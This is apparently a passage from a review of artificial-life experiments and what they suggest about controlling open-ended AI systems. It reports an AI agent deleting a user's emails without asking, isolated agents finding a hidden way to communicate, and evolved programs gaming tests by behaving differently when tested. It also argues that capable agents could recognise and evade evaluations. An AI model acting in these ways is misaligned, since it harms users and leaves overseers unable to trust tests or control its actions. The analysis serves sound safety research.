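Barbieux and Canaan set up their runs by hand and judged the results by watching them, so the experiment does not show how often such a crash occurs or how many organisms usually survive it. The greater resilience is also uncertain, because fewer organisms share the energy after a crash, and even the greedy kind might do well for a while. An experimenter could separate these explanations by saving organisms from before and after the crash, placing equal numbers of each in fresh copies of the same world, and counting how often each group dies out.

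### Borrowed code in Tierra

Evolving programs can stay within a limit and still defeat its purpose. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a system in which self-copying programs share a memory of 60,000 instructions. A program may write only in its own block of memory and in the block it has reserved for its offspring. Ray compares this protection to a cell membrane. Programs may read and run code anywhere, including in another program's block. When the memory is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts removing programs, mostly old ones and those that cause many errors.

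Ray wrote the first program, which was 80 instructions long, and every other program descended from it. To copy itself, it does the following:

1. It searches for the markers at its start and end, and subtracts their positions to find its length.
2. It reserves a block of that length.
3. It searches for the marker of its copying routine and runs the routine.
4. It releases the finished copy as a separate program.

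One flipped bit in instruction 42 changes the marker of the copying routine, 1100, into 1110, which marks the end of the program. The mutant therefore measures its length as 45 and copies only its first 45 instructions, so its offspring has no copying routine. When the offspring searches for one, it continues into the surrounding memory, usually for up to 200 to 400 instructions, and may reach the routine of a complete program nearby. That routine copies whichever program called it, so the offspring can reproduce as a parasite without ever writing in its host's memory.

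These parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. They copied themselves faster than their hosts because they were shorter, but they needed hosts nearby. When hosts became scarce, the parasites' searches failed, and the resulting errors moved them up the reaper's queue. The hosts then recovered, and the cycle repeated.

Evolution also produced defences against parasites, and a way round one of them, without breaking the write protection. Some hosts of 79 instructions resisted the original parasite, and a parasite of 51 instructions later got round their resistance. Other hosts became "hyper-parasites". When a parasite called a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine kept control and loaded the parasite's processor with the hyper-parasite's own position and length, so from then on the processor made copies of the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites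 to extinction.

Ray wanted to see forms of life that nobody had designed, so he studied the parasites instead of removing them. An operator with a different aim could make this kind of parasitism impossible by extending the protection to stop programs from running each other's code. But a limit can easily leave other ways for the unwanted behaviour to arise. Setting the mutation rate to zero was not enough to stop evolution when parasites were present, because they copied inaccurately and mixed pieces of code from different programs. Ray also had to require every program to produce exact copies.

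Ray set one limit outside the soup. Tierra's programs run only on a simulated computer with its own machine language, so to the real computer they are data. Ray chose this design partly because programs evolving in real machine code might become viruses that are hard to eradicate.

### A test that evolution got round

An experimenter who has no rule that makes an unwanted behaviour impossible may try to remove it by testing. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how this went wrong for Charles Ofria in Avida. In Avida, programs compete for the resources they need to reproduce (*Origin of life in a digital microcosm*, 2017). Avida runs a program faster if it performs certain calculations, so that program also reproduces faster.

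Ofria was studying how populations cope with high mutation rates. Programs could adapt by reproducing faster or by becoming less sensitive to harmful mutations, and Ofria wanted to study only the second. The simulation therefore paused at every mutation, put the mutant in a separate test environment, and measured how fast it reproduced. If the mutant reproduced faster than its parent, the simulation deleted it. Reproduction rates stayed level at first, as intended, but then began to rise. Ofria needed three attempts to stop the increase.

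| What Ofria did | What evolved |
|---|---|
| Tested each mutant on the same fixed inputs | Programs that stopped reproducing when they received those inputs |
| Drew the test inputs at random, as in the main world | Programs that performed the profitable calculations only some of the time |
| Tracked rates along each line of descent in the main world, and deleted any program that outpaced its ancestors | No further way round the limit |

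Selection could cause this without the programs having any information about the test. The test deleted fast mutants that were also fast under test conditions. The fast mutants that remained behaved differently under test, and their descendants filled the world. In the soup of Z80 programs that learned to calculate polynomials, some programs also came to behave differently under test, although nobody was trying to suppress anything.

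Random inputs helped because the programs could no longer tell the test from the main world. But a program that performs a calculation half the time has a 50% chance of passing a single test, and may then use the calculation in the main world. Testing each mutant ten times would cut that chance to about 1 in 1,000. Selection could then favour programs that perform the calculation only a tenth of the time, which would have a 35% chance of passing all ten tests. These programs would gain less speed from the calculation, so repeated testing would slow the rise in speed but not stop it.

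The third method worked because it measured reproduction in the main world, so there was no separate condition in which a program could behave differently. The account is first-hand and gives no figures for how far the rates rose or how many runs showed the effect, but the sequence of failures makes the explanation convincing.

### Guaranteed or only discouraged

Ofria's test was a deterrent that made fast reproduction less likely to persist, and its success depended on which mutants arose. Tierra's write protection is a guarantee, because the simulated computer blocks a forbidden write whichever program attempts it. A limit is guaranteed if it would still hold with the worst possible rule in place of the learned or evolved one.

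| World | What the simulation guarantees | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Flow-Lenia | The total amount of matter stays the same | One species acquires most of it |
| Biomaker CA | Plant cells cannot create nutrients or take them from other cells | Every plant dies |
| Tierra | No program writes in another's memory | A program runs another's code |
| Avida with Ofria's first test | Nothing about how fast programs reproduce | Programs reproduce fast outside the test |

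A guarantee of this kind is one of the few facts about an automaton's future that can be determined from its rule. Conservation avoids the undecidability that Kari proved for limit sets, because a total that no single step can change will stay the same forever, so checking one step is enough. *Number conserving cellular automata* (Durand, Formenti and Róka, 2018) gives a method that decides, in time proportional to the size of the rule, whether a rule always preserves the sum of its cells' values.

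Conservation has been found to simplify the behaviour of many automata, but it does not make behaviour predictable in general. *Universality and Decidability of Number-Conserving Cellular Automata* proves that a number-conserving automaton can simulate any one-dimensional automaton. A number-conserving version of rule 110 would therefore keep its total forever, but questions about its other behaviour would remain undecidable.

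The guarantee also has to hold for the program itself, not just for the physics it imitates. Lehman and colleagues describe virtual creatures that Karl Sims evolved to swim. The simulation calculated motion in small time steps, and its errors built up when body parts moved quickly. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts, which gave them free energy and unrealistic speeds. Nothing in the code prevented this, although it is impossible in real water.

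Even a correctly enforced limit may apply to the wrong quantity. In another case from the same collection, researchers evolved repairs for faulty software and limited how much processor time a candidate could use, to prevent programs from running forever. Some of the evolved programs slept forever instead, which kept them within the limit because a sleeping program uses no processor time. A limit on elapsed time would have stopped them.

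### What limits do to variety

Requiring conservation excludes almost all very simple automata. *Number Conservation via Particle Flow in One-dimensional Cellular Automata* (2019) finds that only five of the 256 elementary rules keep the number of 1s constant. One leaves every cell unchanged, two shift the whole row left or right, and the other two are rule 184, known as the traffic rule, and its mirror image. So few rules qualify because the cells have only two states and interact only with their nearest neighbours. With more states, conserving automata can simulate all the others.

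Conserving mass in Flow-Lenia removed a whole class of behaviour but increased the variety that a researcher is likely to find. Most random rules in ordinary Lenia leave an empty or overrun grid. Plantec and colleagues acknowledge that Flow-Lenia's patterns are often static or slow, but a random search also found patterns that move, spin or divide.

For the journal version, Plantec and colleagues compared three worlds over 500,000 steps, with five runs of each. One had a fixed amount of matter. In another, the simulation regularly removed patches of matter and added new creatures in one corner. In the third, matter constantly decayed and creatures had to replace it by eating food. The team measured diversity by how far apart the species' lists of weights were. Diversity kept growing in the world with fixed matter. In the food world it rose faster at first, then levelled off. It was by far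 the lowest in the world with removals, even though the simulation kept adding new species there.

This suggests that having to find food narrows the range of species in the long run, but the measure is crude. Two different lists can produce the same creature, and the lists can drift without limit. The published formula also divides by the number of species instead of the number of pairs, so it gives higher values to worlds with more species.

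Another measure, evolutionary activity, adds up each species' mass over the time it survives. The world with removals scored highest and the one with fixed matter lowest. When Plantec and colleagues divided the scores by the total mass in each world, the order reversed. A comparison between looser and tighter limits on mass can therefore depend entirely on whether the scores are adjusted for total mass.

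Tierra provides more direct evidence that closing a gap can do harm. Ray started a soup with programs of 20 different sizes, none of them parasites, and switched evolution off. After 30 million instructions, only the eight smallest sizes remained. When Ray repeated the experiment with the 45-instruction parasite added, 16 sizes, including the parasite, remained after 35 million instructions. The parasite seems to have kept the strongest competitors from crowding out the rest. Preventing programs from running each other's code would have removed that effect along with the parasite. Ray reports only one run of each kind, so repeating both with many different starting arrangements would show how large the loss usually is.

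## What carries over to larger AI systems

Tierra would have been easier to control but probably less varied if Ray had stopped its programs from running one another's code. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) expect AI developers who use *open-ended search* to face a similar trade-off with more at stake. Open-ended search keeps producing new things without a fixed goal, as biological evolution does. Developers might use it to invent new kinds of neural network, new learning algorithms or, most ambitiously, artificial general intelligence.

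### Control against creativity

In ordinary training, the designer writes down a goal for the computer to optimise, whereas in an open-ended search the designer only sets up conditions that might lead to something useful. Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish what the designer wants (the ideal objective), what the search rewards (the explicit incentives) and what the resulting agents pursue (the agent incentives). Evolution selected only for survival and reproduction, yet it produced people with desires of their own. Hunger, for example, helped our ancestors survive but now leads many people to overeat.

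Something the designer wanted can get lost between one level and the next, but Ecoffet and colleagues do not want to eliminate every such loss. People pursue art, justice and knowledge for reasons other than having more children, and a society organised purely around reproduction would lose most of what people value. An open-ended search may therefore work best when its products outgrow the incentives that created them. Much of AI safety research, by contrast, tries to keep a system's incentives aligned with those its designers intended.

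Petri Dish NCA is meant to produce worlds that stay interesting, but each species in it learns to gain territory. There is no sign that a species also has aims of its own, so these worlds offer little evidence about agent incentives.

Ecoffet and colleagues offer few confident recommendations, but they propose several lines of research:

- Run a search for a while, copy it, and continue the copies with different random numbers. If the copies end up alike, the outcome is fairly predictable.
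- Train a controller that receives an exact statement of the goal and learns which incentives lead the search there.
- Develop automatic methods of interpretation, because a search may invent designs that would take people enormous effort to understand by hand.
- Let people choose which products the search builds on, perhaps with a model of their preferences making most of the choices.
- Find useful designs without ever running a dangerous one. A simple test would be to look for new robot behaviours without trying any that crashes into a wall.
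- Train agents in a rough simulation and test them in a more accurate one that stands in for the real world.

Darlow's branched worlds come close to the first proposal, and they diverged within 94 steps even when nobody changed anything. Avoiding every dangerous design looks hardest, because it requires knowing what a design will do before running it. A built-in limit, such as Flow-Lenia's fixed amount of matter, can exclude an outcome in advance, but only if somebody can define that outcome exactly.

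Attempts to steer living systems have had mixed results. Breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the problem they were meant to solve. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest studying control in systems where mistakes do little harm, provided that those systems are representative of the ones that matter.

### Must advanced AI be open-ended?

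Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that an AI that can outperform people at a wide range of tasks must be able to keep making discoveries. They think a fixed dataset is unlikely to be enough, because discovery depends on trying things, seeing the results and choosing what to try next.

They call a system open-ended if an observer finds its products both novel and learnable. If ℓ(t, T) is the observer's expected error in predicting product T after seeing the first t products, the two conditions are:

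Novel: for every t and every T > t, some later T′ has ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T)

Learnable: for all t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T)

The first condition means that something harder to predict is always to come, and the second means that seeing more of the past always helps with prediction. A television showing random noise soon stops being novel. One that keeps switching to unrelated channels stays novel, but watching the old channels does not help predict the next.

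Under this definition, a deterministic automaton on a finite grid cannot be open-ended forever, because it must eventually repeat, and an observer with enough memory could then predict every step. It might still be open-ended for as long as anyone watches. Berdica and colleagues cite this work as a reason to seek open-endedness, but the score in PBT-NCA rewards only novelty and diversity, so a world could score well even if no observer gets better at predicting it.

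Learnability also matters for safety. Hughes and colleagues point out that people cannot oversee a system when they no longer understand what it produces, and that such a system would also stop being open-ended for them. This is a good reason to make new products understandable, but understanding may come too late. For example, Ray could explain how Tierra's parasites worked only after they had evolved.

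In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) use the same definition to argue for dedicated safety work. If later products are always harder to predict, passing a safety test today is weak evidence that they will be safe. Parts that are safe separately may also interact harmfully, and small early differences can make an outcome hard to reproduce or explain. Sheth and colleagues propose oversight that adapts as the system changes, limits on how much each product may differ from the last, and safety testing throughout the run.

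One example from Sheth and colleagues is an OpenClaw AI agent that began deleting a user's emails after the software that compressed its memory dropped an instruction to ask first. They present such cases as early signs of the problem. This case is good evidence that an agent can lose a constraint during a long task, but the agent was not conducting an open-ended search.

They also claim that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two must worsen the third. They do not prove this, and Flow-Lenia is a partial counterexample because conserving matter prevented runaway growth and also made varied patterns easier to find. Some limits seem to reduce variety more than others.

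Some researchers hope that groups of agents will learn to cooperate and regulate themselves, but Sheth and colleagues argue that coordination in a controlled setting is not evidence of reliable safety. Darlow's ecosystem supports their caution, since the simulation itself helped the species coexist.

*Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) agrees that the mechanism behind open-endedness also makes a system hard to constrain, so it recommends building in human oversight and limits on self-modification from the start. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) is more pessimistic. It concludes that a society of AI agents cannot continuously evolve itself, remain completely isolated and keep its safety unchanged all at once, because information about the safety constraints inevitably decays.

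Even if that is true of values the agents hold, it need not apply to limits that the surrounding software enforces, such as Flow-Lenia's fixed total amount of matter. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) lists an open problem of identifying which safety properties could stay fixed in this way through a series of updates. Many properties people want from AI, such as honesty, are much harder to define than an amount of matter.

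### A learned rule in physical bricks

An easier question is whether a learned local rule still works outside a simulation. In *Smart Cellular Bricks for Decentralized Shape Classification and Damage Recovery*, Moreno, Faina and colleagues (2025) ran an NCA on plastic-covered, cube-shaped bricks, each with a small processor, a coloured light and connectors on all six faces. When people join the bricks into an object, the bricks must jointly classify it as a plane, chair, car, table, house, guitar or boat. No brick receives its position or a view of the whole object.

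Each brick holds 28 numbers. One marks it as alive, 20 are hidden channels, and seven are votes for the categories. The brick reads the numbers of the bricks it touches and updates its own with a network of about 26,000 weights. Moreno and colleagues trained this rule in simulation on 487 shapes, each made of 16 to 562 cubes.

| Category | Training shapes | Accuracy in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Tables | 125 | 99.7% |
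| Boats | 114 | 99.3% |
| Planes | 103 | 99.5% |
| Guitars | 68 | 97.0% |
| Chairs | 61 | 99.7% |
| Cars | 10 | 98.6% |
| Houses | 6 | 85.0% |

The overall accuracy was 98.97%. Every shape counts equally, so the six houses barely affect it, and giving every category equal weight would lower it to 97.0%. More importantly, it was measured on the training shapes, so it does not measure performance on new ones.

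The researchers then copied the rule to real bricks without retraining it. They built a plane, a guitar, a boat and a table, each with between 26 and 197 bricks, and tested each shape three times. Every brick reached the right answer in every run. In the examples they show, this took at most 23 update cycles, or about 70 seconds, and the answer stayed correct until the test ended at cycle 60.

Accuracy did not visibly drop from simulation to hardware, but the comparison is small. Twelve runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%, and Moreno and colleagues did not build a house, the hardest category. They had also prepared for imperfect hardware by having each brick send its message five times per cycle and replace any missing messages from its neighbours with default values. In simulation, cells skipped half their updates at random, whereas the real bricks update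 every time.

To test the effect of faults, the researchers silenced 5%, 10% or 15% of the bricks, with five runs for each shape and rate. Accuracy held up well for most shapes at 5%, and it fell little for the plane and boat even at 15%. The guitar was more fragile because one silenced brick in its neck can cut the object in two. In a 26-brick guitar, a 5% failure rate is about one brick, so which brick fails matters more than the rate.

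The bricks also recognised a table with five short legs, a boat with its bridge off-centre and a smaller plane, but they mistook a smaller table for a chair. Four examples are too few to estimate how often the rule would recognise a new shape.

Sakana AI's *Smart Cellular Bricks* (2026), which describes the completed work, adds a version that classifies shapes and detects missing neighbours. Its average accuracy in detecting damage is 94.8%. In simulation, the rule could regrow most shapes from a few cells, and the largest assemblies had more than 18,000 cubes. The real bricks cannot move, so a physical object cannot yet repair itself. Hutson reports in *These smart bricks know what object they make up* that Sebastian Risi, the senior researcher, sees educational toys as a near-term use.

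The bricks are also harder to observe than a simulated grid. They switch off their Wi-Fi during a test because it could disturb communication, so an observer sees only their coloured lights until they upload their hidden channels at the end. Recomputing every cell's update to catch interference is easy in simulation, but with the bricks it would have to wait until the test was over. Moreno and colleagues tested silent bricks but not bricks that send false messages. That is an obvious next test, because adversarial cells have succeeded against a digit-classifying NCA.

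### Groups of language-model agents

Language-model agents are very different from NCA cells. Researchers often study groups of them with the *naming game*, in which two agents meet, each chooses a word, and both gain if the words match. The population often settles on one word, even though only matches between pairs are rewarded. Earlier experiments also found that populations could develop biases that single agents did not show.

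*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the outcome depends on which agents can meet. The study simulated 1,000 to 100,000 agents based on four language models, with each agent remembering its last five interactions. In some populations any two agents could meet, while in others agents met only their neighbours in a network.

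In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word usually won in every kind of network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. When any two agents could meet, "she" beat "he" in 95% of runs with 1,000 agents and in all larger runs. When each agent had only four neighbours, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents and all runs with 100,000. The agents followed the same policy in both cases, so nobody could have predicted the winner by inspecting a single agent without information about the network.

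Keeping the same neighbours also mattered. One pair of words never produced agreement in a fully mixed population but did on sparse networks, and only because repeated meetings linked the neighbours' memories. The mean-field calculation for two-state automata that store a bit failed for a similar reason, as it ignored how cells in the same state cluster.

Passaro and colleagues then started with 10,000 agents that all used one word and replaced some with committed agents that always used the other. On the most uneven network, the median share of committed agents needed to change the population's choice was 3% when they held the best-connected positions, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they held the least-connected positions. For most of the models, the share needed was also smaller on networks than in fully mixed populations. As with the guitar's neck, a few units in the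 right positions can have a large effect.

These results support a comparison with cellular automata, but the experiment made its agents unusually similar to automata. The researchers simulated the meetings with precomputed tables, which gave the probability that each model would choose each word for every possible memory, instead of calling a language model each time. The tables closely reproduce the models' behaviour in this game, but agents in real use can write anything, plan ahead and use tools.

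Direct simulations suggest that general patterns transfer better than exact numbers. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), language-model agents that reached agreement did so 2 to 28 times faster than simple agents in the classical naming game. In one run with 24 agents, which the researchers chose as an illustration, six committed members overturned an established convention within 162 interactions. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) calls language-model simulations still unreliable, and uses simple agents because every mechanism can be understood and switched off. It is best to use both kinds of model, developing explanations with simple agents and testing them with language-model agents.

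### Which findings carry over

Findings from small worlds may carry over to large AI systems because the two share some mechanisms. Their units respond mainly to what reaches them locally, and each response changes what other units do next. Training or selection rewards something measurable that stands in for what the designer wants. This can produce behaviour that no single unit has. Avida's programs got past Ofria's tests through variation, selection and a difference between the test and the main world. Developers who keep discarding AI systems that fail a test, and build on those that pass, create the same conditions.

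The first argument against applying these methods to larger AI systems is that researchers have less access to them. Researchers can record every number in a small world, copy it and start again, as PBT-NCA does with whole ecosystems. A company can save its model's weights and an agent's records, but it cannot restore the websites, customers and other companies' agents that the agent has dealt with. Successes such as CARL's are therefore weaker evidence about larger systems, because they depended on restarting after mistakes. Darlow's comparisons also needed exact saves, and tracing the first replicator needed a label on every byte.

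Limited access makes failures of prediction more worrying, though. Even with the complete rule and recording, researchers needed long runs to find out whether an NCA would keep its pattern. Prediction is unlikely to be easier for someone with less information about a more complicated system.

The size of the units mainly weakens results that depend on checking every case. Miotti and colleagues could prove that their circuit matched the Game of Life because there were only 512 cases, and nobody can list every input to a language model. Larger units may be easier to interpret in one respect, because a language model can write out its reasoning and a hidden channel cannot. Sheth and colleagues suggest using such records for oversight, though an overseer would still have to test whether the written reasons are what caused the behaviour.

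Language also makes some kinds of control easier. The goal-guided salamander could follow only the five commands used in its training, while a person can give a language-model agent an entirely new instruction. The small number of commands an NCA can follow therefore has little bearing on these agents.

An agent that can recognise a test and reason about its purpose can get past it more directly than Avida's programs could, so the Avida case is a stronger warning for such agents. Estimates based on a series of clean test runs become less reliable, because they assume that the agent behaves the same way in use as in testing. Measures such as high-order entropy also become less useful if agents can learn what an observer is measuring and adjust to it.

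Built-in limits may also be less reliable in larger AI systems. A wall in Petri Dish NCA holds regardless of what the species learn, but separation between language-model agents depends on ordinary software, which may contain gaps that capable agents can find. In August, an investigation by METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had discovered a way to communicate.
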